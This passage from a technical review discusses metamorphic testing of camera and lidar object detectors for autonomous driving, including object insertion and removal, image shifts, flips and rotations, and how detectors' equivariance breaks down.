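Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest such chain reactions as one possible reason for distant changes, but they don't measure how common they are. In this example the violation exposes a real fault, because three cars are visible in both images and the detector reports two in the first and one in the second. More training may not help much, because the network did find all three cars. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would keep all three but leave more duplicate boxes elsewhere. A tester with access to the candidate boxes can identify this cause by checking whether the missing car had a box before suppression.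 Customers of a commercial service generally can't do that. Some newer detectors, based on a design called DETR, are trained to report each object only once, so they don't need suppression.

The remaining effects come from the network itself. It computes the features for one object from a region that includes the background and usually extends beyond the object's box. Rosenfeld and colleagues examined a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box didn't help. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". They then put random noise outside the box, and the label changed to "dog". They suspect interference from the surrounding pixels is the root cause of most of the failures they saw.

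Surroundings can help a detector recognise an object that is small or half hidden. Networks also learn which objects tend to occur together. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) reports that erasing one object from an image significantly affects what classification and segmentation networks predict for the rest. If pasting in an object makes a detector miss a pedestrian who is still visible, the detector is at fault. How much the fault matters depends on the scene. A failure caused by placing an elephant among bookshelves is weak evidence about how a detector behaves in traffic. But strange combinations don't fully explain the failures, because Rosenfeld and colleagues saw similar ones when they copied objects to another place in the same picture.

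Pasting an object into an image creates abrupt edges that ordinary photographs lack, and a network may respond to these edges instead of the object. One way to check would be to paste a car-shaped patch of road where the car was pasted. If the detector still misses the neighbouring object, the edges probably caused the error rather than the car.

### Better places for the object

MetaOD's search measures distance to the edge of a bounding box, which fits poorly around objects that aren't roughly rectangular. Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues instead compute a heatmap of the pixels that most influence the detector's prediction for an object. They draw a contour around the hot region and move the cut-out towards it, making 100 images each at 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 0% of the starting distance. They also try to avoid any overlap, which prevents most occlusion problems.

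Their detector was a version of YOLO modified to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They tested only objects that it detected with a score above 0.7. Surprisingly, objects with low uncertainty failed more often than those with high uncertainty, so a tester can't safely skip the low-uncertainty ones.

They also compared two ways of retraining, which helps to interpret the gain that Wang and Su reported. One used training images with objects pasted where failures had occurred, and the other used images with objects pasted at random positions. The average failure rate was 14.2% before retraining. It fell to 10.3% with three objects per image at the failure positions, but was between 13.1% and 16.5% with random positions. The choice of position therefore matters, and extra pasted images don't do much by themselves. However, even in the best case, 26% of the tested objects failed more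 often after retraining. The second test also used pasted images, so part of the improvement could come from the detector getting used to pasted edges.

Other testers tried to insert objects at physically plausible positions. In *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021), Shao argues that a detector's failure on an unnatural image may not reflect its real ability. Shao's method estimates the photograph's vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the edges of the road appear to meet, and uses it to reconstruct the vehicles in three dimensions. It can then add a vehicle to an empty stretch of road at a size that fits the distance. Shao chose 500 driving photographs from Apollo's dataset for the experiment.

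### Removing and replacing objects

Testers can also reverse the relation. If they erase an object o from a photograph, the detector should return the old boxes minus the one around o:

D(x ⊖ o) = D(x) ∖ {b_o}.

*Object Removal for Testing Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing object detectors for driving by removing objects from images. Removing an object can't hide its neighbours, so it avoids the occlusion problem, but it may reveal a neighbour that was hidden. If a van stood in front of a cyclist, software has to invent the part of the cyclist that the van concealed, and nobody knows what the detector should return there.

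*ObjTest*, an open-source tool, can insert, remove and replace objects. To remove an object, it masks it and passes the image to LaMa, an inpainting program that fills the hole with plausible background. To replace an object, it then pastes a different one into the gap. The evaluation applied all three operations to everyday photographs from COCO and VOC and to driving images from BDD100K, using three sizes of the detector YOLOv5. Unlike MetaOD, ObjTest starts from labelled images and updates the labels, so it can also catch an object that the detector misses both before and after the change.

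Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, built a prototype that removed cars by inpainting but left removal out of their tests. The filled areas had visible distortions and odd lighting that hinted at the missing car, and the correct labels for those areas were unknown.

### Changing the image and its labels together

Woodlief and colleagues' approach, semSensFuzz, changes an image and its human-made labels together, so that each new image comes with its own correct answer. They started with Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people had labelled every pixel, spending more than 90 minutes on each image. The systems under test also label pixels ("road", "car", "person") instead of drawing boxes.

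Pixel labels account for real occlusion. When an inserted car covers part of a truck, the expected labels for the covered pixels change from "truck" to "car", so the system only has to label the visible part as truck. The test also checks the inserted car's pixels, whereas MetaOD excludes the inserted object.

To keep the images realistic, the tool pastes each object at the same pixel position that it had in its original photograph, and only if three conditions hold:

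- both photographs have their vanishing point in the same quarter of the image
- the lower left corner of the object's box falls on road
- the object's median brightness is within about 2% of that of the area it will cover

Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 images, a third with an added car, a third with an added person and a third with a recoloured car. They ran five leading systems on all of them and recorded an inconsistency whenever a system's share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. They found 1,210 inconsistencies across 884 images, about 0.6% of those tested. Added cars accounted for 877 of the inconsistencies, added people for 280 and recoloured cars for 53. In one of the worst cases, a car pasted in front of a truck led EfficientPS to label part of the truck as a building, and its share of correctly labelled pixels fell by 23.3 points.

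The threshold explains much of why this rate is so low compared with MetaOD's results. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so one percentage point is roughly 21,000 of them. A pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 150 high covers fewer than 9,000. A system could lose that pedestrian entirely without the test counting an inconsistency, and for driving this would be a much worse error than mislabelling part of a building.

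Many of the inconsistencies were also false alarms. The three researchers inspected every image that had lowered a system's score by five points or more, and rejected it if any one of them found it unrealistic. Of the images that caused drops of five to ten points, they rejected at least two thirds for three of the systems, about half for the fourth and none for the fifth. Typical problems were wrong perspective, mismatched light, missing shadows and a car pasted on top of a person walking a dog. Rejecting an image takes a few seconds, so a few hundred images can be checked quickly, but the false alarms make the raw counts unreliable for ranking systems.

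In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied similar edits to traffic lights. Their tool adds copies of lights to a labelled photograph, moves lights sideways by one box width, rotates them, or switches red and green. The relation is D(T(x)) = g(D(x)). For example, if the tool turns a red light green, the detector's label should change to green and its box should stay put. They tested four detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD) on two datasets. Edits to the lights lowered mAP by 36.5% on average, and rotation lowered it most, by 63.9%. Sometimes a detector found the altered light but missed an unaltered one, which is the same neighbour effect that MetaOD tests for.

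The large average probably overstates the danger. Lu and colleagues had people inspect the altered images from one dataset, and the inspectors judged 32% to 56% of those with added, moved, rotated or recoloured lights to be unnatural. Rotation turns vertical lights into horizontal ones, which may have been rare in the training data. Lu and colleagues' mAP also averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95, and for an object as small as a traffic light, a shift of a pixel or two is enough to fail the stricter thresholds.

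MetaOD's retraining results give little evidence that training on altered images makes detectors better in general. Retraining raised mAP on altered images by 67.5%, but mAP on the original photographs changed very little, with small gains for three detectors and a small loss for Faster R-CNN.

### Objects drawn by generative models

Diffusion models, which generate images from text, can draw a new object into a photograph and blend it with its surroundings. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to put unusual objects on roads. They tested four detectors that look for whatever a text prompt describes, along with the older Faster R-CNN.

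They checked whether the detector finds the new object, which MetaOD does not test, but not whether it still finds the neighbouring objects. With the prompt "object", the best detector, Grounding DINO, found 86% of the real obstacles in the original photographs and 84% of the generated ones. Those figures are generous, because they count every box with a confidence above 0.1, and the original photographs had about ten unmatched boxes per image.

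The position of an object mattered more than what it was. The same few scenes repeatedly produced misses, whatever Stable Diffusion drew in them, while most scenes produced none. This supports MetaOD's focus on searching for positions.

Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. On the real photographs, the detector YOLO-World found 133 of 179 obstacles when Mütze and colleagues asked for an "object on the street", but 9 when they asked for an "obstacle on the street". Without editing any images, a tester could use the metamorphic relation that two prompts that mean the same thing for a given scene should produce the same boxes.

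Generated objects don't have a cut-out's hard outline, but Stable Diffusion sometimes drew no object, changed only the background, or removed something already there. Mütze and colleagues had to discard those images by hand. A tester using MetaOD's relation would need to be especially careful about removed objects, since in the test results they would look like objects the detector had missed.

There is some evidence that carefully generated objects do not disturb the detection of neighbouring objects. *MObI* (2025) describes a diffusion model that edits camera images and lidar scans together. It tests the model on nuScenes by replacing 372 objects with newly generated versions of the same objects and running a camera-lidar detector on the result. It reports a small loss in detection performance and describes the boxes around untouched objects as almost identical to before. This test is easier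 than MetaOD's because each scene keeps the same objects in the same places, so the replacement creates little new occlusion and no strange combinations of objects.

*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model to keep a car and redraw everything around it. The detector's error guides the model towards surroundings in which the detector misses the car. This directly tests how much a detector depends on context, but a search that can redraw the whole street will find failures that may never occur in ordinary traffic. Generators for training data are also starting to insert several objects into an image, as in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026). A tester who did this would have to add the objects one at a time to find out which one caused the detector to miss a neighbouring object.

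## Flipping, shifting, scaling and rotating the image

MetaOD leaves the original objects where they are, so their boxes should not move. If a tester applies a flip, shift, scaling or rotation T to the whole image x, every object moves and the boxes from detector D must move with it: D(T(x)) = g(D(x)). Network designers call this property equivariance, and *R2Det* (2024), a paper on rotation in object detection, defines it with the same equation. These tests need no cut-outs, and no pasted object can hide its neighbours. The hard part is working out g, the change the boxes should undergo.

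### Where the boxes should go

An image is W pixels wide and H pixels high. A box in it has its upper left corner at (x1, y1) and its lower right corner at (x2, y2), with both corners measured from the top left of the image.

| Change to the image | Required box |
|---|---|
| Left-right flip | (W − x2, y1, W − x1, y2) |
| Shift by a pixels right and b down | (x1 + a, y1 + b, x2 + a, y2 + b) |
| Scaling by a factor s | (s·x1, s·y1, s·x2, s·y2) |
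| Quarter turn clockwise | (H − y2, x1, H − y1, x2) |

Flips, quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels only rearrange the pixels, so they lose no detail unless part of the image leaves the frame. Rotation by other angles and scaling have to compute new pixel values by blending old ones.

Some software numbers the pixels from 0 to W − 1 and flips x to W − 1 − x. A tester who mixes the two conventions puts every expected box one pixel off. For a pedestrian 10 pixels wide, that alone lowers the IoU to 9/11, or 0.82.

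The flip is the oldest of these tests. Henderson and Izquierdo (2015), in *Reflection Invariance*, showed that object detection could give different results for a picture and its mirror image. *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?* (2015) measured the disagreement for programs that locate objects and their parts, such as the features of a face. None of them gave fully symmetric results, although all had mirrored images in their training data. The disagreement also correlated strongly with the true error, so testers can use it, which they can measure without labels, to pick out images worth labelling.

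*SVQA-R1* (2025) applies the same check to a multimodal language model. When the image flips, the model's bounding boxes should move and its answers about left and right should swap.

### Good reasons for a detection to change

A shift or rotation can push an object out of the frame. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) calculates what share of each object remains in the picture and uses it to decide whether the new caption should still mention the object. Someone testing a detector can do the same with bounding boxes and leave out objects that are mostly outside the frame. Alternatively, they can place the image on a larger black canvas so that no part of it is lost.

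Shrinking an image destroys detail. A pedestrian 20 pixels high is 10 pixels high at half scale, and a detector may be right to report nothing there. Enlarging an image may let the detector find a distant car that it missed before. The subset relation therefore suits both cases better than equality. Every detection in the original should also appear in the enlarged image, and every detection in the shrunken image should also appear in the original.

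Many detectors resize each image to a fixed size before processing it, which undoes most of the tester's scaling. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) varies the image size to check whether this resizing step affects predictions of where people will walk. To change the size of the objects in the detector's input, the tester has to shrink the picture and fill the rest of the frame with a border.

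Flipping an image causes problems when the difference between left and right matters. The trajectory study flips a map of labelled regions instead of the photograph, because the word "Slow" painted on a road becomes unreadable when mirrored. A "keep left" sign becomes "keep right", so g has to swap those two classes as well as move the box. Flipping also moves traffic to the other side of the road. The relation still holds for a car detector, because a car is still a car on either side. But if the detector was trained only where people drive on the right, a failure may matter only to someone who plans to use it where people drive on the left, such as in Britain.

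A flipped photograph also differs in subtler ways from any that a camera would have taken. *Visual Chirality* (2020) found that neural networks are good at recognising mirrored photographs. They can use text, watches and shirt collars as cues, as well as traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in the pixels.

### Rotating a box when the object's shape is unknown

An ordinary detection box has horizontal and vertical sides. If the image is rotated by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, the correct new box depends on the shape of the object inside, which the old box doesn't specify.

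The usual rule rotates the old box and draws an upright box around it. For a box of width w and height h, rotated by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, the new one measures

w′ = w cos θ + h sin θ, h′ = w sin θ + h cos θ.

Suppose the object is an ellipse that exactly fills a box of 100 by 50 pixels, and the tester rotates the image by 10 degrees. The rule gives a box of about 107 by 67 pixels. The ellipse itself needs only

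w′ = √(w² cos² θ + h² sin² θ), h′ = √(w² sin² θ + h² cos² θ),

which is about 99 by 52. Both boxes have the same centre and the smaller lies inside the larger, so their IoU is the ratio of their areas, 0.72. A perfect detector would fail a test with a threshold of 0.75. At 45 degrees its IoU would be 0.56.

The mismatch can be worse for thin objects. If a pole lies along the diagonal of the same box and the 10-degree rotation turns it towards the horizontal, it needs a box of 107 by 32 pixels. The IoU is then 0.48, which is below even the usual threshold of 0.5. If the rotation goes the other way, the IoU is 0.84.

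Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, studied this problem because developers use the same rule to make rotated training images. They searched for the shape that gives the best guess on average when the real shape is unknown, and found that it was an ellipse. For randomly generated shapes, the box based on the ellipse still had an average IoU of only about 0.73 with the correct box.

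They then trained the detector RetinaNet with each kind of box and tested it on rotated COCO photographs, taking the correct boxes from the objects' labelled outlines. With the usual rule, AP was 35.2 on upright images and 18.5 at 30 degrees. With the ellipse, it was 38.2 and 30.0. Training with the usual rule made the detector draw oversized boxes. A metamorphic test that used this rule would give those boxes higher scores and could rate the better detector lower.

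A tester can avoid the problem by rotating the image only in quarter turns or by using a detector that returns tilted boxes. If the test needs small angles, for example to imitate a slightly crooked camera, the tester can calculate the new box from the object's outline if a segmentation network supplies one. Otherwise the test should probably count only objects that vanish or appear, and ignore how well the boxes fit.

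### What one pixel does to a detector

Shifts have no such ambiguity, so they can be tested strictly. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each of the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set on a black canvas one pixel wider and one pixel taller than the image. The unchanged image fits on this canvas in four positions, and they ran three detectors on all four versions.

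They used human labels and looked for the combinations of positions with the highest and lowest AP. AP is calculated from a single ranked list of detections from all images, so the best position for one image depends on the positions chosen for the others. Trying every combination would take 2^10,000 calculations, so they went through the images one at a time and kept whichever position gave the best (or worst) AP for the whole set.

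| Detector | AP, unshifted | AP, worst positions | AP, best positions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

In these scores, a detection is correct if its IoU is above 0.5. The differences are about as large as the gaps between the three detectors, so a one-pixel shift could change which one seems best. In one example, the same animal was labelled an elephant in one version and a cow in another.

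The table shows that many individual detections are unstable, even though the gains and losses mostly cancel out in an average. The differences don't mean that a detector loses five points when a camera moves by a pixel, because Manfredi and Wang chose the worst position separately for each image, and the unshifted score lies near the middle of the range.

This also affects how to read their results for larger shifts. On 100 images, the difference for RetinaNet grew from 6.2 points with shifts of up to 1 pixel to 11.5 with 3 pixels, 16.7 with 7 and 21.5 with 15. But the number of versions of each image also grew, from 4 to 16, 64 and 256. The best of 256 tries will beat the best of 4 even if long shifts are no more harmful than short ones, which could explain much of the growth.

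*Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) found a similar sensitivity in CRAFT, a program that detects text in photographs. Shifting an image by only one or two pixels significantly changed CRAFT's output.

When Wang and colleagues inserted new objects near existing ones, they found that the existing objects with low uncertainty were the less stable ones. They estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its predictions varied. The pattern may be different for shifted images, but if it holds, allowing more movement for boxes that the detector is unsure about could give the extra tolerance to the more stable objects. Objects with the highest accuracy scores almost never failed, but that score includes the overlap with a human-labelled box, so a tester without labels can't use it.

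### Why detectors are sensitive to small shifts

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the input by a pixel should shift the output by a pixel. Other parts of the detector break this property.

Downsampling is probably the main reason a detector's output changes when the image shifts. Detectors repeatedly halve the resolution of their internal feature maps, often by keeping the larger value of each pair of neighbours or by skipping every second position. For example, the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 0 1 0 0 when the larger value of each pair is kept. If the row first shifts right by one position, the pairs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the result is 0 1 1 0, in which the object is twice as wide. After five halvings, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels line up with the grid.

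Signal engineers call this aliasing, and the standard remedy is to blur a signal before downsampling it. Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors with this blur. For Faster R-CNN, the difference between the best and worst scores fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. They report a similar improvement for RetinaNet, from 5.1 to 3.4, but the best and worst scores listed are 7.2 points apart, so one of those numbers must be wrong. Blurring before downsampling can't remove all the aliasing. *UNet-AF* (2026), which describes an image-to-image network, also filters the upsampling layers and the activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers.

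Networks usually pad the image with zeros so that their filters can operate at the edges, and later layers can use those zeros to work out where an object is in the frame. This is useful in ordinary photographs, where the sky is at the top and the main subject is near the centre. To see how much this matters, Manfredi and Wang repeated the test on aerial images, which have no such arrangement. The differences were smaller but still between 4.8 and 5.8 points.

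The output grid is coarser than the image. RetinaNet's finest grid has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels, and each cell has several anchors, which are preset boxes that the network adjusts to fit an object. During training, a one-pixel shift can change which anchor is matched to a car. CenterNet has no anchors, but its grid is still four times coarser than the image. Giving it a full-resolution grid reduced the difference only from 8.1 to 7.6 points, and ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

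The confidence cut-off and non-maximum suppression then magnify small changes. For example, if two overlapping boxes have almost equal scores, a tiny change decides which one suppression deletes.

Manfredi and Wang also combined the detections from all four positions. This raised CenterNet's AP at the 0.5 threshold by 2.2 points, but the detector had to run four times per image, which is a heavy computing load for a moving car.

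### Transformers and newer detectors

Vision transformers have a similar grid problem because they cut the image into square patches and process each as a unit, so a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) also attributes the problem to positional encodings, which give the network each patch's location, and to designs that compare patches only within fixed windows.

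*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) measured how much the position of the patch grid matters for labelling the pixels of street scenes. Averaging the results for four grid positions raised the score from 52.9 to 53.5 and the time per image from 21 to 88 milliseconds. Four ordinary shifts of the image gave 53.2. The average effect is therefore small, as it was for Manfredi and Wang's detectors, but this doesn't rule out large changes to single objects.

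Turning an image hurts performance far more than shifting it. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested pixel labels based on DINOv2, a widely used pretrained transformer. The score was 0.76 both for normal images and for images shifted with wraparound at the edges, but 0.48 for upside-down images and 0.46 after a quarter turn. A version without positional encoding, called NoPE, did about as badly on the turned images, so the network has probably just learned what upright objects look like.

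*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) provides the closest evidence for current detectors. It tested Faster R-CNN, a recent YOLO model and three transformers (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE), but changed one object in each photograph instead of the whole image. It filled the resulting hole with LaMa, the inpainting program that ObjTest uses. On a scale where 1 means that AP was unaffected, the detectors averaged 0.94 when the object moved, 0.81 when it shrank, 1.05 when it grew and 0.57 when it rotated. Shrinking roughly doubled the number of missed objects. The drop for rotation may overstate the effect of tilting the whole camera, because a rotated object looks odd in an upright street and the editing may leave visible traces.

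### Building equivariance into the detector

Most work on rotation concerns aerial photographs, where a car can point in any direction. A front-facing camera on a road vehicle stays roughly upright, so for driving, rotation-equivariant detectors mainly show how much equivariance a designer can achieve and what trade-offs it involves.

Rotation-equivariant detectors commonly apply each filter in several orientations, but downsampling can still break the equivariance, as *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. If a row has four positions numbered 0 to 3, skipping every second one keeps 0 and 2, but if the row is reversed first, it keeps 3 and 1. With five positions, it keeps 0, 2 and 4 either way. Wu and colleagues therefore added a layer that makes each even-sized map one position smaller before halving it. The strictly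 equivariant detector reached an mAP of 79.1 on a standard aerial dataset, compared with 78.5 without the extra layers. The gain was small, and the added layers made the network larger.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *S3E-Det*, ran what amounts to a metamorphic test on a similar detector, which returns tilted boxes. They paired the boxes from the two outputs and computed

E = 1 − 2 × (sum of the IoUs of the matched pairs) / (n + n′),

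where n and n′ are the numbers of boxes in the two outputs. E is 0 if they agree perfectly and 1 if no boxes match. It averaged 0.02 for quarter turns and 0.66 for the other angles tested. Blending the pixels can't directly account for the second figure, because rotating the image and turning it back altered it by only about 1%. The detector has filters for four orientations, and between them it has no guarantee of consistency. These figures come from a single image, so they say little about how often a typical detection would change.

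Even for quarter turns, the guarantee does not cover the final boxes. *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026) states that the guarantee excludes converting the network's output into boxes and removing duplicates. A metamorphic test covers those steps too.

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and turns the image upright before detection. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) trains a small network to choose the orientation. Without this step, the score of Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects as well as detecting them, fell from 45.6 on upright COCO images to 27.7 averaged over all four orientations. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) made the orientation step twice as fast.

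Making a model robust to one transformation doesn't make it robust to the others. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) made image classifiers much more robust to shifts, but the classifiers handled rotation and scaling no better than before.

Developers can also keep the architecture unchanged and make the metamorphic relation a training goal, by adding a penalty whenever the outputs for an image and its changed version disagree. This goes further than adding shifted or flipped images to the training data, and the evidence for that approach here is poor. Of Manfredi and Wang's three detectors, only CenterNet was trained with extensive changes of this kind, including random crops, and it was the least stable. It also differs from the other two in design, so the training may not be the cause. Like the relation itself, the penalty does nothing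 when the detector misses a pedestrian in both images.

### Rotating or mirroring a whole lidar scan

Lidar boxes avoid the shape problem because they can point in any direction. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) writes a box as (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ), with a centre, three dimensions and a heading. If the tester rotates the scan by an angle φ about the vertical axis, the required box is

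(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ, z, l, w, h, θ + φ).

Mirroring the scan from left to right changes y to −y and θ to −θ. Both formulas are exact for the boxes, but it is unclear whether a real lidar could have produced the new points.

A spinning lidar fires its beams at fixed vertical angles and at regular steps as it turns. If the lidar is level and the tester rotates the scan about the lidar's own axis, every point keeps the vertical angle of a real beam, and a rotation by a whole number of steps reproduces the beam pattern exactly. But many datasets measure positions from another point on the vehicle. If the lidar is one metre in front of that point, a half turn about that point moves the centre of the beam pattern two metres back, to a position it never has in the detector's training data.

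Rotating or mirroring a scan also transforms other artefacts of the sensor. The vehicle's own body blocks some of the beams, so a quarter turn moves the blind area in front of the bonnet to the side. A sweep slightly distorts moving cars, and a mirrored scan contains the distortion of a lidar spinning the other way. These effects are small for most objects. Large rotations are a bigger problem for a lidar that faces only forwards, because they put objects outside the sensor's field of view.

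Shifting a whole scan is less realistic than rotating it, because the gaps between a lidar's beams widen with distance. If the shift moves a car from 40 metres away to 20, the car keeps the same number of rows of points, but a real car at 20 metres would have about twice as many. Moving a single car causes the same problem. Scaling the scan around the lidar keeps every point on its beam, but it also changes the size of the cars, so only changes of a few per cent are plausible.

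The detector can also break the relation even when the scan is realistic. Apollo's older segmentation network takes eight numbers for each cell, including the cell's direction from the lidar, so it can learn to treat the road ahead differently from the road beside it. Its grid of square cells also lines up with itself only after rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The original PointPillars starts from preset boxes that point either along the road or across it, and a 45-degree rotation leaves most cars halfway between the two. In a system like Apollo, the tester must also rotate the map, or the region of interest will no longer cover the road.

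A quarter turn about the lidar's axis is the cleanest test for a spinning sensor, because both the beams and the grid still line up afterwards. If the detector loses a car after this rotation, the sensor pattern is unlikely to be the cause. Smaller angles better resemble a vehicle turning a corner, but when one causes a failure, testers need to check where the rotated points landed.

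## Adding, removing and moving objects in lidar scans

In principle, MetaOD's relation applies to lidar unchanged. If a tester adds a car to a scan, the detector should report the same boxes as before, plus one for the new car. But scans are harder to edit than photographs. A photograph with a car pasted into it is still a complete grid of pixels, while adding points to a scan may produce one that no lidar could have recorded. Researchers have also studied lidar less than cameras. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how tests differ from real driving, counts 17 studies of lidar perception and 40 of camera perception.

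### What a lidar would record

Suppose a lidar sits 1.8 metres above a flat road. Like the HDL-64E, it has 64 beams about 0.43 degrees apart and fires them every 0.2 degrees as it spins. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high stands 20 metres ahead with its back to the lidar. At that distance the beams are 15 centimetres apart vertically and 7 centimetres apart horizontally, so about 10 rows of 26 points, or 260 points, land on the car. At 40 metres both gaps double, and the car returns about 65 points. The number of points on an object is inversely proportional to the square of its distance.

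A tester who copies the car from 20 metres to 40 metres therefore has to discard three quarters of its points. Copying it from 40 metres to 20 requires generating the same number of new points.

The car also blocks the beams behind it. Its shadow widens from 1.8 metres at the rear bumper to 3.6 metres at a distance of 40 metres from the lidar. For a lidar at height H and a roof at height h whose far edge is d metres away, the shadow on the road ends at

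d × H / (H − h).

If the car is 4.5 metres long and its roof is flat, that gives 24.5 × 1.8 / 0.3 = 147 metres, which is beyond the HDL-64E's range. The road directly behind the car should therefore have no points out to the edge of the scan, except for the occasional one recorded through the car's windows.

An identical car directly behind the first, 40 metres from the lidar, would be in this shadow except for its top 19 centimetres. The beams are 30 centimetres apart at that distance, so the lidar would record one row of points on the car or none, and a detector would be right not to report it. As with photographs, the tester has to leave such objects out of the comparison. This is easier with a scan, because the tester can count how many points each object has lost.

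### One insertion

Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *SHIFT3D* (2023), insert computer-generated cars into recorded scans. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe the new car by a function g, which is negative inside the car, zero on its surface and positive outside it.
2. Draw a straight line from the lidar to each point in the scan, to reconstruct the beam that produced the point.
3. Calculate g at sample positions along the line. If it is never negative, the beam misses the car and the point stays where it is.
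4. If g is negative somewhere, search for the place where the beam enters the car and move the point there.

For example, a beam that points 3 degrees downwards might meet the road 34 metres away. If the tester puts the car 20 metres ahead, the beam hits the back of the car 75 centimetres above the road. The method moves the beam's point there, which leaves a gap in the road at 34 metres. A beam that points 6 degrees downwards would meet the road after 17 metres, in front of the car, so its point doesn't move. Because the method only moves existing points, the new car automatically has a realistic density of points and a shadow.

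Chen and colleagues also require that the car touches the ground and doesn't overlap anything already in the scene.

The method cannot add points where the original scan has none. A pulse that went into open sky left no point to move, so the top of a tall lorry might be missing. The method also assumes that every beam that hits the car returns, but with real lidars some do not. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, 2023) lists this among several errors in simulated scans. Some points should be missing and others are spurious, materials and shapes are inaccurate, and some pulses should return several echoes (for example, when one hits both the edge of a car and the wall behind it).

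Each new point also needs a reflected intensity, which depends partly on the paint and angle of the surface. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because their detectors use only the positions of the points. A tester of Apollo's older segmentation network couldn't, since two of the eight numbers the network takes as input for each cell are intensities. In *Point Cloud Recombination*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025) get around the problem by scanning physical targets with a real lidar and inserting those measurements into other recordings.

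*TauLiM* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for inserting objects into lidar scans, built around a single metamorphic relation, because existing datasets contain too few objects and too few types of object. The tool has three modules, which configure the scan, filter coordinates and insert the object. If the system under test also uses a camera, the tester has to add the same object to the camera image, as MultiTest does.

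### One removal

To remove the car, the tester finds its points, for example by taking everything inside its labelled box except the road surface. The tester then extends the beam that produced each point past the car, works out what it would have hit, and moves the point there. If the beam would have hit nothing within range, the tester deletes the point.

In the example, ten beams each leave a row of points on the car. Without the car, six of them would reach the road within 40 metres of the lidar. If the road is flat and empty there, the tester can calculate where their points belong. The other four would travel further and might hit a hedge, a cyclist or another car. The car hid whatever was there, so the scan contains no record of it.

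One solution is to assume that the removed object hid only bare road. The scene is then partly invented, but the tester knows what is in it, and the equality D(x ⊖ o) = D(x) ∖ {b_o} applies. Another is to borrow the background from a scan made a second or two earlier or later, when the lidar had a different view. This requires a continuous recording, such as those in SemanticKITTI (*A Dataset for Semantic Scene Understanding using LiDAR Sequences*), which has ten scans per second. Borrowed points work well for buildings and parked cars but not for traffic, which has moved in the meantime. They may also include a cyclist whom the removed car had hidden, so the detector may correctly report more objects than before. The tester then has to use the weaker relation D(x) ∖ {b_o} ⊆ D(x ⊖ o).

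The simplest way to remove a car from a scan is to delete its points and leave its shadow. If the detector still reports a car there, it may have learned that a shadow of that shape usually has a car in front of it. That inference is reasonable because it holds in almost every real scan, so the violation would be hard to call a fault.

Objects partly hidden by the removed car are a problem for all three solutions, because some of the extended beams should land on parts of those objects that the lidar never recorded. It is simplest to remove only objects that don't hide part of another object.

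### Moving an object

Moving an object means removing it and inserting it elsewhere. The easiest way to move a car is to rotate its points around the lidar, which keeps the car at the same distance and turns it by the same angle. The same sides of the car then face the lidar and the number of points doesn't change, so the tester only has to make sure that the ground is at the right height in the new place.

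Other moves need information that the scan doesn't contain. A lidar at one position records at most two of a car's four sides, so turning the car on the spot can expose a side with no points. Moving the car closer leaves it with fewer points than a real car would have at that distance. For these moves, the tester needs a complete model of the car and has to insert it into the scan as a new object.

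### When the system labels points instead of drawing boxes

In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) edited real scans to generate more than 50,000 tests for five leading lidar systems. They aimed for scenes that are rare in existing datasets while preserving certain properties of realistic scans. They also generated the expected outputs automatically.

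The relation is simpler for these systems because they assign a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. If the tester inserts a car by moving points, each point in the source scan corresponds to exactly one point in the follow-up scan. The moved points should be labelled "car", and all other points should keep their labels. The tester needs no overlap threshold, confidence cut-off or rule for pairing boxes. Real occlusion causes no false alarms either, because a hidden part of an object has no points to label.

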